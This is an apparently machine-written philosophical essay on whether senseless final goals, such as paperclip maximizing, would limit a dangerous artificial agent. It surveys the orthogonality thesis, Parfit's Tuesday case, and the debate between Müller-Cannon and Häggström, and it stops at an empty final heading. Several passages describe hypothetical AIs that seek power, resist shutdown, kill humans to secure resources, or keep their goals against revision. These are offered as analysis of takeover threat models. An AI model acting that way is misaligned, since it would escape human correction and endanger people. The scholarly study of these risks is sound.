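# Whether irrational final goals would make an artificial agent any less dangerous

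## How intelligence, rationality and final goals are told apart

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a desire can be irrational in itself. Some hold that reason only helps people get what they want. Others hold that some things are senseless to want, and that a person who wants them is making a mistake however cleverly they pursue them.

The dispute now matters in practice because several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe begin with an artificial agent, a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of goals, and many of those goals look senseless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as they can. If goals can be irrational, these plausibly are, and one might hope that such a goal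 would hamper the agent pursuing it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what one means by intelligence, rationality and danger.

### Means, ends and two ways of going wrong

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom gives the example of a tax return. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but most people do because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of things they care about.

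Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to whatever goals one has. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), Niko Kolodny and John Brunero describe it more briefly as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives an everyday example of failing to do this, in which a woman intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, but does not intend to get on her bike. Kolodny and Brunero cite another example from the philosopher John Broome, in which a hotel guest who intends to live knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him.

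Neither person needs to have a false belief. Philosophers who write about instrumental rationality often have only this sort of incoherence in mind. By their standard, a driver who wants to reach Memphis but stays on the wrong highway because he believes it is the right one has done nothing irrational. The wider definition is the useful one for judging what an agent can do, because the driver won't reach Memphis even though his attitudes are consistent.

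Other criticisms do not concern whether a person's attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's example is a man who bets his life savings on a horse race. People who call this irrational mean that he has strong reasons not to do it, and they need not suppose that his beliefs and intentions clash. But the man presumably wants the money for something, so the fault may lie in his choosing a poor way to get it. A clearer example would involve something he wants for its own sake. Suppose he wants to suffer great pain next year, expects no benefit from it, and knows that he will hate it at the time. Even if he arranged the pain very efficiently, most people would still think that something was wrong with the desire itself.

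A substantive condition is a proposed rational requirement on what an agent wants, beyond consistency and good choice of means. Some philosophers, including Broome, do not call such requirements "rational". They agree that people can have reasons against a course of action, but reserve the word "rationality" for coherence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip note that this disagreement may be partly about words.

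### Intelligence and final goals as separate axes

Bostrom's best-known claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis, which says that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants are independent of each other. A brilliant agent or a dim one could, in principle, have almost any final goal.

The thesis allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds that the thesis concerns what is possible. It therefore doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine whichever goal they liked, or show which goals real machines are likely to have.

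He pairs the thesis with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any project. A sand-counting machine could work out that it will count more sand if nobody switches it off, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. He chose the word because some philosophers, including one he had particularly in mind, use "rationality" for something more demanding.

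### The man who does not care about Tuesdays

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defended the more demanding use with an imaginary case he called Future-Tuesday-Indifference. A man cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and he cares equally about every part of it except future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. But if on Sunday he must choose between a very painful operation on Tuesday and a much less painful one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday.

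Parfit rules out explanations that might excuse the man's preference. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he alone will feel the pain. He has no peculiar theory of time, and he understands that Tuesday is an arbitrary division of a conventional calendar. Parfit allows that a person might sensibly choose the worse of two pains as a penance or to toughen himself for later ordeals, but this man has no such purpose and is simply indifferent.

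Parfit thinks the man's choice of the worse pain is irrational. The man could defend it only by saying that the agony will fall on a Tuesday, which Parfit thinks is no reason at all, and as he writes, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

The man's preferences are consistent at any one moment. Leaving pleasures aside, on Sunday he prefers whichever future has the least total pain, not counting pain on future Tuesdays. This rule can rank any two futures and never runs in a circle, unlike the preferences of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which Parfit also counts as irrational. The man's preferences do change when Tuesday comes, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Richard Yetter Chappell, 2009) reports Sharon Street's distinction between him and a man who stays indifferent even on the day. Parfit's objection is to what the man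 wants on Sunday and does not depend on that change.

On Parfit's view, the man fails to respond properly to how bad the pain will be, and making his desires consistent would not by itself correct this. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell considers the alternative that rationality requires only that a person's desires avoid arbitrary distinctions, so that the man's fault is minding Wednesday's pain while not minding Tuesday's. The man could then correct the fault by ceasing to care about agony on any day of the week, which Chappell observes would only make his error worse.

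Parfit also does not think a desire is irrational just because it is odd. He finds nothing irrational in hating the squeak of chalk while tolerating very similar noises, and he calls a desire for there to be parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". His clearest examples of irrationality are patterns of concern that draw an arbitrary line. He imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after. This man would accept three weeks of pain thirteen months from now to escape two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Another imagined man, the Within-a-Mile-Altruist, gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his house but will not help those a quarter of a mile further on.

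Parfit's second, broader charge is that some desires aim at something "in no respect worth desiring". A machine that wants only paperclips draws no arbitrary line among paperclips, so if its goal is irrational, the reason is probably that an endless supply of paperclips with no further use is not worth wanting. The difference between the two charges matters because a goal with an arbitrary exception might affect an agent's planning in a way that a merely pointless goal does not.

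Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which he treats as a matter of degree. This report uses "criticizable goal" to mean a final goal that fails some proposed substantive condition, whether or not that condition is correct.

### Why Humeans see no question here

Many philosophers think that none of these conditions is correct. They look back to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that a man who would sooner see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not thereby going against reason. On the view that now carries Hume's name, people can be wrong about the facts, or bad at choosing means, but their final goals are beyond rational criticism. Parfit (1995), in *An Interview with Derek Parfit*, described this as the dominant view in much of philosophy and economics, and rejected it. (Whether Hume held it is less clear. Kolodny and Brunero note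 that many scholars read him as a sceptic about practical reason of every kind, the instrumental kind included.)

Humeans may be able to agree with Parfit about the operation. Chappell discusses David Sobel's proposal that if the man will have a reason on Tuesday to escape the pain, he has a reason now to help bring that about. The principle seems sensible, but Chappell doubts that it fits the spirit of a theory that bases reasons on the agent's own present desires. It also gives the man only a reason to act, while Parfit wants him to have a reason to *care* about next Tuesday too.

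The question of whether irrational final goals make an agent less dangerous arises only if final goals can be irrational, as philosophers like Parfit hold and Humeans deny. A Humean could still ask whether a goal like Future-Tuesday-Indifference hinders the agent that has it, but would regard this as a question about psychology or engineering rather than reason.

### What "less dangerous" could mean

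Even if some substantive condition on rationality is correct, an agent that fails it might count as less rational but be otherwise unchanged. Kolodny and Brunero describe a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits perfectly with his desire. On a theory that ties reasons to what is valuable, he ought not to intend this and so counts as less rational, but that doesn't stop him from pressing the button.

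A condition might also *limit* an agent, so that an agent that fails to meet it can do less. Failures of instrumental rationality limit an agent almost by definition, as Broome's hotel guest illustrates. Whether failing a substantive condition also limits an agent is an open question. Bostrom treats Parfit's man as a case of grading alone. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), suspected instead that anyone very skilled at prediction and planning would be unable to stay so indifferent to his future self.

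"Less dangerous" is also ambiguous. In the most obvious sense, an agent is less dangerous if it is less able to reach its goals. Here, that ability means planning effectiveness, or how far the agent's plans achieve its goals, judged strictly by those goals. When Parfit's man books his agony for Tuesday, he gets exactly what he wants at the time of booking. An onlooker who counts the booking as a mistake is judging it by the onlooker's own goals.

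An agent might instead be less dangerous because it is less likely to have harmful goals, meaning goals whose pursuit would hurt people. Whether a goal is irrational seems a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Parfit thinks that a person with no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. He does consider the Within-a-Mile-Altruist irrational, though most people would prefer the altruist as a neighbour.

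An irrational final goal might also make the agent easier to stop or bargain with. Parfit's man shows that a single criticizable goal can make someone easier to bargain with in some cases and harder to deter in others. On Sunday he would agree to a dreadful Tuesday in return for relief from a mild headache on Wednesday, so a rival could win his cooperation by offering very little. But he would ignore a threat to hurt him next Tuesday, so someone who could make only that threat would find him harder to deter than an ordinary person.

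Suppose two agents have the same information and resources, but only one has a final goal that fails a correct substantive condition. The question is whether that failure makes the agent less able to reach its goals, less likely to have harmful ones, or easier for others to stop or bargain with. The comparison must allow the agents to differ in planning skill, because an irrational goal might limit an agent by making it worse at planning.

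## The view that a criticizable goal lowers an agent's rationality and not its power

Bostrom answers that a goal could be as irrational as Parfit thinks without making the agent any worse at planning. He covers the point in barely a page, but other writers have since offered arguments that make it much harder to dismiss.

### Bostrom's argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

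1. The orthogonality thesis concerns intelligence, in Bostrom's sense of instrumental rationality, and makes no claim about rationality in any richer sense.
2. Parfit's man could have this kind of intelligence in full.
3. If the man is irrational, he is therefore an irrational agent who may also be highly intelligent. He is no counterexample to the thesis, and Bostrom can leave open whether Parfit is right about him.
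4. Anyone trying to work out what a system will do needs to know how skilled it is. Whether its goals meet a standard of reasonableness is a separate matter.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that Parfit's man could be a perfect planner, which Bostrom asks his readers to grant. The claim is appealing. To get his operation on a Tuesday, the man has to know which surgeons work that day, how long the waiting list is and how to persuade the hospital to move the date, and his indifference gives him no false beliefs about any of this.

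Bostrom thinks it can matter whether a system's behaviour is prudent or morally justified, but that people should not overlook systems that fail such tests and are "nevertheless very powerful and able to exert strong influence on the world". He also thinks that skill makes an agent more predictable in one respect, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. An observer who knew only that a machine was extremely capable could guess that it would seek resources and try to survive. The observer would learn more from being told the machine's goal, but probably nothing further from being told that a philosopher had judged that goal irrational.

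The argument also does not depend on perfect planning. Bostrom remarks that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. An agent whose goal led it to make a few isolated mistakes might still be far more capable than any human.

### Agents that cannot see moral facts

Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligent machine might not behave well even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. The machine might plan impeccably but lack some faculty needed to fully understand these facts, much as Parfit's man might lack a sensitivity to the reasons his future pain gives him.

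Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), describes what he calls the motivating belief objection. Some true beliefs might motivate whoever holds them, and if more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, some goals may be unavoidable for a very intelligent agent. Bostrom replies that a strong enough desire could override the motivation from such beliefs, or that an agent could become very skilled without ever acquiring them. He adds that engineers might even build a powerful system with nothing in it that resembles a belief or a desire.

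Danaher expects committed moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts, to reject the appeal to strong desires, because they will regard moral beliefs as the beliefs most likely to override such desires. He finds it harder to rebut the suggestion that a skilled agent might never acquire those beliefs, since an agent can get what it wants without knowing the truth about everything.

This view assumes that an agent can be skilled at planning without having moral insight. A machine that had to outwit people would need to know what they consider right and wrong. But it could presumably know this the way an anthropologist knows the taboos of a distant society, without feeling bound by them.

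### Efficiency and ideal agents

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis at greater length. Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations and prefers "efficiency", the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the familiar vocabulary but treats "superintelligence" as interchangeable with "superefficient algorithm".

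The substitution changes how some claims sound. Armstrong finds it plausible at first hearing that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". A claim can sound ridiculous and still be true, but if it loses its appeal when one word changes, the appeal probably came from that word.

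Armstrong's more substantial argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to get as much reward as possible. One can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so that the agent receives reward when the goal is met. AIXI is then more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant. This holds for any reward signal, and the model includes no test of whether the rewarded outcome is worth wanting.

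No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong adds another thought experiment, in which an agent with AIXI's impossible resources wants paperclips and designs a paperclip-making AI that could run in the real world. The agent would find the most effective possible design. If that design is any good, then a capable paperclip maximizer is possible, even if its designer is not. Armstrong says that anyone who denies that a capable agent could have some particular goal must also accept surprising consequences. For example, they must think that a rich and highly motivated human society could spend a million years trying to build such an agent and fail, and that no course of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent with that goal.

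A determined sceptic could accept those consequences, since the thought experiment does not prove that the best available design would be a good one. AIXI also shows only that great skill is compatible with very different reward signals, not quite that it is compatible with very different goals for the world. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about AI alignment, notes that a computable relative of AIXI can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If such an agent is rewarded for paperclips, it wants the reward, and wants paperclips only as a way to get it.

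### Making paperclips for money

Arbital gives a simpler argument that doesn't depend on ideal agents. Suppose that some aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in earning the money. They would estimate how many paperclips different plans would produce and look for a plan that would produce many. According to Arbital, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at finding such plans as people doing it for pay. This is a stronger claim than that such an agent could exist, because it means that pursuing a strange goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it, and that the agent need not be complicated, inefficient or defective in any way.

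To see why, write N for the number of paperclips made and E[N | π] for the number that a planner expects if it follows plan π. A contractor working for the aliens expects to earn 1,000,000 × E[N | π] dollars. Multiplying every plan's score by a million does not change which plan has the highest score. If running today's factories at full speed would yield ten billion paperclips, and spending five years on better machinery first would yield fifty billion, the contractor will choose the machinery for the sake of the money. A paperclip maximizer will choose it for the sake of the paperclips. An analyst who cared about neither could write a report that put the same plan at the top, and all three would need the same knowledge of steel prices, labour and engineering. (A real contractor would also want weekends off, which if anything favours the maximizer.)

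The same holds in the standard mathematical model of rational choice. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible final outcome and chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this procedure is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. One can replace a sensible ranking with a senseless one without changing the rest of the procedure. Tarsney acknowledges that treating an agent this way is a substantive assumption, and Armstrong notes that neural networks and humans, among others, don't have a separate utility function to swap out.

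*Orthogonality*, part of an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a paperclip maximizer would not quit out of boredom, using the example of tiny titanium cubes. A parent who had to sell cubes to feed a family would keep going even after noticing that cubes are dull, unless some other work would feed the family too. An agent whose calculations about cubes directly control its actions would also keep going, because dullness has no influence on what it does.

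Arbital argues that a capable paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism even if it were curious about nothing but paperclips. Anyone who thinks the maximizer would lose out by neglecting the subject has described a better plan for making paperclips, and a capable maximizer would notice that plan too.

A false belief, unlike a criticizable goal, can make an agent less capable. Arbital considers whether arguments like these would equally support the existence of brilliant minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. It concedes that one popular argument, that the space of possible minds is so vast that it must contain nearly everything, seems to support both. The argument from paid work does not, because a planner that adds wrongly will order the wrong amount of steel, whatever it wants the steel for. A planner that prefers paperclips to human welfare can still make the same forecasts as everyone else,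 because it uses that preference only to rank the outcomes.

### What the comparison with paid work leaves open

The contractor has a sensible final goal, or at least an ordinary one. Perhaps people can plan well for paperclips only because the work serves a life that makes sense to them. An agent whose only final goal is paperclips might have to avoid thinking about certain things to stay committed, which might make it stupid.

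Arbital accepts that its stronger claim would be false if a paperclip maximizer needed "defects of reflectivity" to stop it realizing how pointless its goal was, or if staying committed to paperclips, as opposed to making them, posed a difficulty that staying committed to kindness did not. The comparison with paid work cannot settle either point, because a contractor paid to make paperclips doesn't need to value them for their own sake.

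Armstrong suggests a way around the problem. People with a gun to their heads will put great effort into almost anything the gunman wants, and the threat does not make them less able. A single AI could be built with parts that play both gunman and victim. A clever part would want only to survive, and a much simpler part would count paperclips and erase the clever part if the count was too low. Armstrong also suggests that if engineers could build an Oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions, they could connect it to a less capable AI that wanted paperclips. The less capable AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then pick the best one for getting paperclips.

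The suggestions seem to deserve more weight as arguments about danger than as arguments about what a single mind could be like. One could object that neither machine is a single agent with a senseless final goal, since the survivor's goal is ordinary and the Oracle may not have goals of the relevant kind. But either machine would make paperclips as effectively as such an agent, so people living near it would have little reason to care about the distinction.

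Smaller losses are also possible. In comments on the Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says 99% confidence in the claim is far too high. An agent might, for instance, have to spend some of its resources keeping its internal processes working towards its goal instead of their own spread. He does not think a modest loss would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete to take over the world, and the productivity of each varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time.

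Christiano also thinks that if some goals do handicap an agent, human values are much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips. If he is right, then even if Arbital's stronger claim is false, there is little reason to hope that senseless goals will hold machines back.

### The goals that do get in the way

Bostrom himself made exceptions to the thesis for goals too complicated for a simple mind and for a wish to be stupid. Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and he excludes several kinds of goal. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a truth that a given reasoner cannot prove) for a more intelligent version of itself, but becoming more intelligent would change which statement it had to prove. An agent that wanted to impress people who would like it to be less efficient would have a reason to become less efficient. And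 no agent could function if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time. Arbital adds impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

In all these cases the goal's content gets in the way of thinking or succeeding, and one can see how without asking whether the goal is reasonable. People might have good reasons to want to be less clever if cleverness made them miserable. A goal that gave due weight to the interests of every living creature might be too complicated for a small mind to hold, although it would be one of the most reasonable goals possible. Counting sand seems senseless as a final goal but takes little memory. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human-like values.

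The exceptions show that what an agent wants can affect how well it thinks. A defender of Bostrom therefore has to check criticizable goals for this effect one at a time. Parfit's man is a harder case than the paperclip maximizer. A contractor can serve one fixed ranking of outcomes, but the man's ranking changes when Tuesday comes. The argument from paid work is therefore weaker in his case, even though he is the example Bostrom chose.

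### Whether the reply wins by definition

Critics sometimes complain that Bostrom gets his result by choosing a convenient meaning for "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) finds three meanings in his later book *Superintelligence*: the ability to perform most or all human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. The critique accepts that an agent with only planning skill might well keep an absurd goal. But an agent with the whole range of human abilities could also ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires, and the critique finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that such an agent would go on wanting only paperclips. Yet Bostrom seems to need the whole range to explain how a machine could do scientific research and manipulate people. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turn a similar complaint into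 a dilemma for the whole case for AI risk.

The case that an agent is dangerous doesn't depend on calling it rational. According to Arbital, if an agent can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy, it makes no practical difference whether anyone calls the agent intelligent or its ends reasonable.

The critique's claim about abilities is more serious, but it seems to underrate planning skill. An agent that excels at finding means to its ends will learn to manipulate people whenever that is the best means available. Armstrong's superhuman AI would beat the best humans at nearly every task, including writing novels and motivating employees, and he argues that it could still have almost any goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the case for AI risk needs only instrumental intelligence,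 and says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. Even moral reasoning could help a machine win people's trust.

Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", however. He assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. That assumption would be false if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to obey. He doubts that such truths exist, but his definition of intelligence does not rule them out.

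I think part of the complaint survives, at least in a limited form, because a definition cannot show that a senseless goal leaves planning skill intact. Defining strength as the ability to lift weights makes clear what to test, but one still has to test some vegetarians to learn whether they can be strong. Likewise, Bostrom's claim that Parfit's man could plan perfectly is a claim about minds, and it needs the kind of support that Arbital and Armstrong try to provide. Arbital states explicitly that its thesis is not meant to be true by definition.

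Anton Geraschenko, another commenter on the Arbital article, notices that the same trick is possible with the word "goal". Defenders of orthogonality told him that circular preferences do not count as goals. If they also excluded every other goal that hampered an agent, they would be left with the claim that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have. A reply to his comment points out that the arguments for AI risk need only non-circular preferences, which the paperclip maximizer has. This seems a fair answer, provided that defenders decide what to exclude before they meet awkward cases.

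Other critics prefer a richer definition of intelligence because of what it would encourage people to build. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence. It warns that the narrower conception helps bring about agents that optimize their designers' goals and cannot question them. That may be a good reason to build a different kind of agent. But the warning would be pointless if capable agents of the narrower kind were impossible, so it doesn't help Bostrom's opponents argue that they are.

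### Possible agents and likely ones

These arguments are about which agents could exist, not how likely they are. Armstrong writes that real designers will have particular methods and aims, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. In the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, one participant calls the thesis useless because it does not quantify probabilities. That is too harsh, because the thesis directly answers people who argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, an argument Armstrong found surprisingly common.

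Whether an agent can keep a goal can depend on its surroundings. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximizer gives up its goal, and offers a huge number of paperclips if it agrees. The maximizer would agree, because that would result in more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases that depend on the agent's environment to argue that not every pairing of goal and intelligence can last in every environment. This does not refute the weaker claim that nearly every pairing can last in at least one environment.

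An argument that such agents are possible needs further premises to show that they would be dangerous. One such premise is that it is difficult to give a system the right goals. Tarsney treats this as separate from orthogonality and is unsure whether it is true. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds significant obstacles for arguments that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue their goals so far that they permanently disempower humanity.

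Some critics think that senseless goals will be rare in capable systems because skills and values develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but Bostrom would presumably reply that machines need not share animals' history. Machines that learn by trial and error may still resemble animals in how their skills and values develop, and experiments with reinforcement learning (training by reward) provide some evidence on whether they do.

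Bostrom claims only that Parfit's man *could* be a flawless planner, which leaves open how likely agents with such strange goals are to plan well. If most of them had acquired their goals through some fault that also damaged their reasoning, then an agent's strange goal would be evidence that it planned badly. A doctor whose patient spends all day counting blades of grass might reasonably check for other problems. For a machine, the strength of this evidence would depend on how it got its goal. A bug that affected the whole system might leave it with both a strange goal and poor judgment, but if an engineer had typed in the wrong objective, the goal would give no reason to doubt the machine's planning.

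## The view that an agent able enough to be dangerous could also criticize its goals

Bostrom's reply allows for a machine that is brilliant at almost everything but never sees that counting sand is pointless. Some philosophers doubt that a mind could have such a specific gap. To outwit humanity, an agent would have to notice what its plans had overlooked and question its own assumptions. These philosophers think an agent that could do this could also question its final goal. On this view, agents able enough to be dangerous would tend to give up senseless goals, even if such goals need not make an agent plan badly.

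### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The best-known version of the argument comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard case that AI threatens humanity's survival roughly as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
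3. Superintelligent AI therefore puts humanity's existence at risk.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses. People who expect AI to escape control usually have in mind something like human intelligence, but much more of it. Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes people in virtually every domain of interest. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The second premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns only what they call instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by the word "intelligence" there. The conclusion does not follow if the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

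Pointing out that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence would not help. The thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the agent's intelligence, and the rest might include the abilities needed to question a goal.

One could try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is in trouble. People reflect on their goals, particularly when two of them conflict, and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Even someone brought up to count sand could come to see that there were better things to do, and a machine that outdid people at nearly everything could presumably see this too. A defender of the thesis might claim that such a machine couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never change them afterwards, or wouldn't act on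 the new ones. But people sometimes do all of these things, so Müller and Cannon think that any of these claims needs substantial new arguments.

Some people argue more simply that instrumental rationality is just a part of general rationality, so an AI that had learned to reason well about nearly everything would be no more likely to fail at reasoning about goals than about black holes. The comparison is of limited help because an agent that couldn't reason about black holes would make some bad predictions, but a paperclip maximizer that never asks whether paperclips are worth making wouldn't necessarily make any.

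If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis can stand, but it is then hard to explain how an agent with only this kind of intelligence could escape anyone's control.

### Seeing beyond the board

Existing game-playing programs have a good deal of instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, yet it does not threaten humanity. Müller and Cannon ask why not, and whether more of the same skill would change this. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even about what the pieces look like. Müller and Cannon call the set of things that a problem-solver takes into account its "frame", after an old puzzle in AI about how a system can determine which of countless facts are relevant to its task.

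The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that does look further. Its goal is to play as well as possible, and it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it won't play at all if someone switches it off. It might even conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to ensure all three. Müller and Cannon observe that this computer is dangerous only because it can reason about things outside the game.

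Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, and the problem he faces hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle shifts, and may realize that she should lose this battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that could take over the world would have to resemble the general. They ask why a chess-playing AI that can see that power stations matter to its chess would stop before seeing that it should think about its goals. They find any such stopping point arbitrary.

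To illustrate this, they imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts that the standard story seems to allow it. It can think that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, that it can't win while turned off, that dominating the world would help, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently cannot think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that one should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

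The second list combines thoughts that a defender of Bostrom would want to separate. One is that stabbing hurts people, a fact that a program scheming against people would need to know. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which a good planner would probably accept because inconsistent goals interfere with each other. The defender has to exclude only the thoughts that would lead the program to care about something other than Go.

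The stopping point also seems less arbitrary given why the frame widens. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the chess computer considers power stations because it wants to play chess. In each case the agent's goal determines what is relevant. The general can be good at her job without asking whether the war is worth winning, and many able commanders seem never to have asked. Müller and Cannon do mention an adult who lets a child win at chess, having decided that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, but this adult presumably never wanted to win for its own sake.

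Still, an agent that can ask what its intermediate goals are for can also ask what its final goal is for, just as a general who can ask what a battle is for can ask the same of the war. Someone who thinks a capable agent would keep a senseless final goal should explain what would happen when the agent questioned that goal.

Müller and Cannon are cautious about what their dilemma shows. They allow that there may be a continuum between strictly instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection, and do not address whether engineers could build something in between. They also think a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. An agent may not need to surpass humans at everything, including ethics, to cause a catastrophe.

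### Why an agent might reflect and change nothing

Häggström answers by going through the four possibilities that Müller and Cannon raise.

He rejects the suggestion that a superintelligent agent would be *unable* to reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can do, and people can reflect on theirs.

He also rejects the suggestion that an AI would revise its goals and then fail to act on the new ones. He uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to bring about, so if its actions haven't changed, neither has its goal.

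The claim that the agent could reflect on its goals but wouldn't is harder to judge. An agent that is any good at planning will think hard about its instrumental goals, but the dispute is about final ones. Häggström notes that people seem to find it useful to step back and look at their lives from outside, and that they do this more than other animals. Perhaps a superintelligent machine would do it even more. He considers this an open question, and the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine.

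The remaining possibility is that the agent would reflect on its final goal and keep it, and here Häggström has an argument. Suppose that something prompts a paperclip maximizer to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still the number of paperclips. If N is that number, as before, the agent will switch only if

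E[N | switch] > E[N | keep].

Suppose an agent whose goal is to make paperclips expects to make fifty billion if it keeps that goal, and only ten thousand, for labelling seedlings, if it becomes a conservationist. It will keep its goal. It may understand ecosystems perfectly well, including why people value them, and this understanding lets it predict how few paperclips it would make as a conservationist.

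Goal preservation is an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goals unchanged, since changing them would usually prevent them from being achieved. There may be exceptions, such as when a stronger agent threatens it. But goal preservation explains how an agent could be able to revise its goals and hardly ever do so.

Häggström also answers the lists of thoughts by distinguishing two senses in which a thought might be accessible to an agent. In the weak sense, the agent can consider whether the thought is true, and in the strong sense, it can come to accept it. A superintelligent Go player could consider every thought on both lists but might not accept them all. This need not be a failing, because a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a false thought, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

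One of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, this is false, because killing everyone has zero utility when the number of wins is held equal. If the claim instead means that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments, or would leave less pleasure in the world after subtracting suffering, the program could work out that it is true. But the program would also need to care about the commandments or the pleasure, and so far nothing has given it a reason to.

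Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily partly because they are confused about what they want. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would be more like a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin, because it would know what it wanted and let nothing distract it. The comparison is slightly awkward, since many addicts would be glad to lose the craving. A paperclip maximizer would not want to lose its desire for paperclips unless that desire interfered with another one.

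Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that the orthogonality thesis allows intelligence and moral reasoning to be related. A superintelligent machine might write better ethics papers than anyone alive without caring about their conclusions. Müller and Cannon take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but on Dung's account the thesis is only that this ability need not change what the agent wants.

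Still, people do change their goals, which is some evidence on the other side. Dung suggests that people's truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for oxygen and food, which they don't revise. Hunger strikers seem to be a problem for this suggestion, because they at least overrule such a drive for something they judge more important. Dung also suggests that machines may differ from people, because a process unrelated to a machine's reasoning may determine its final goals.

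### Whether a goal can stay fixed as understanding grows

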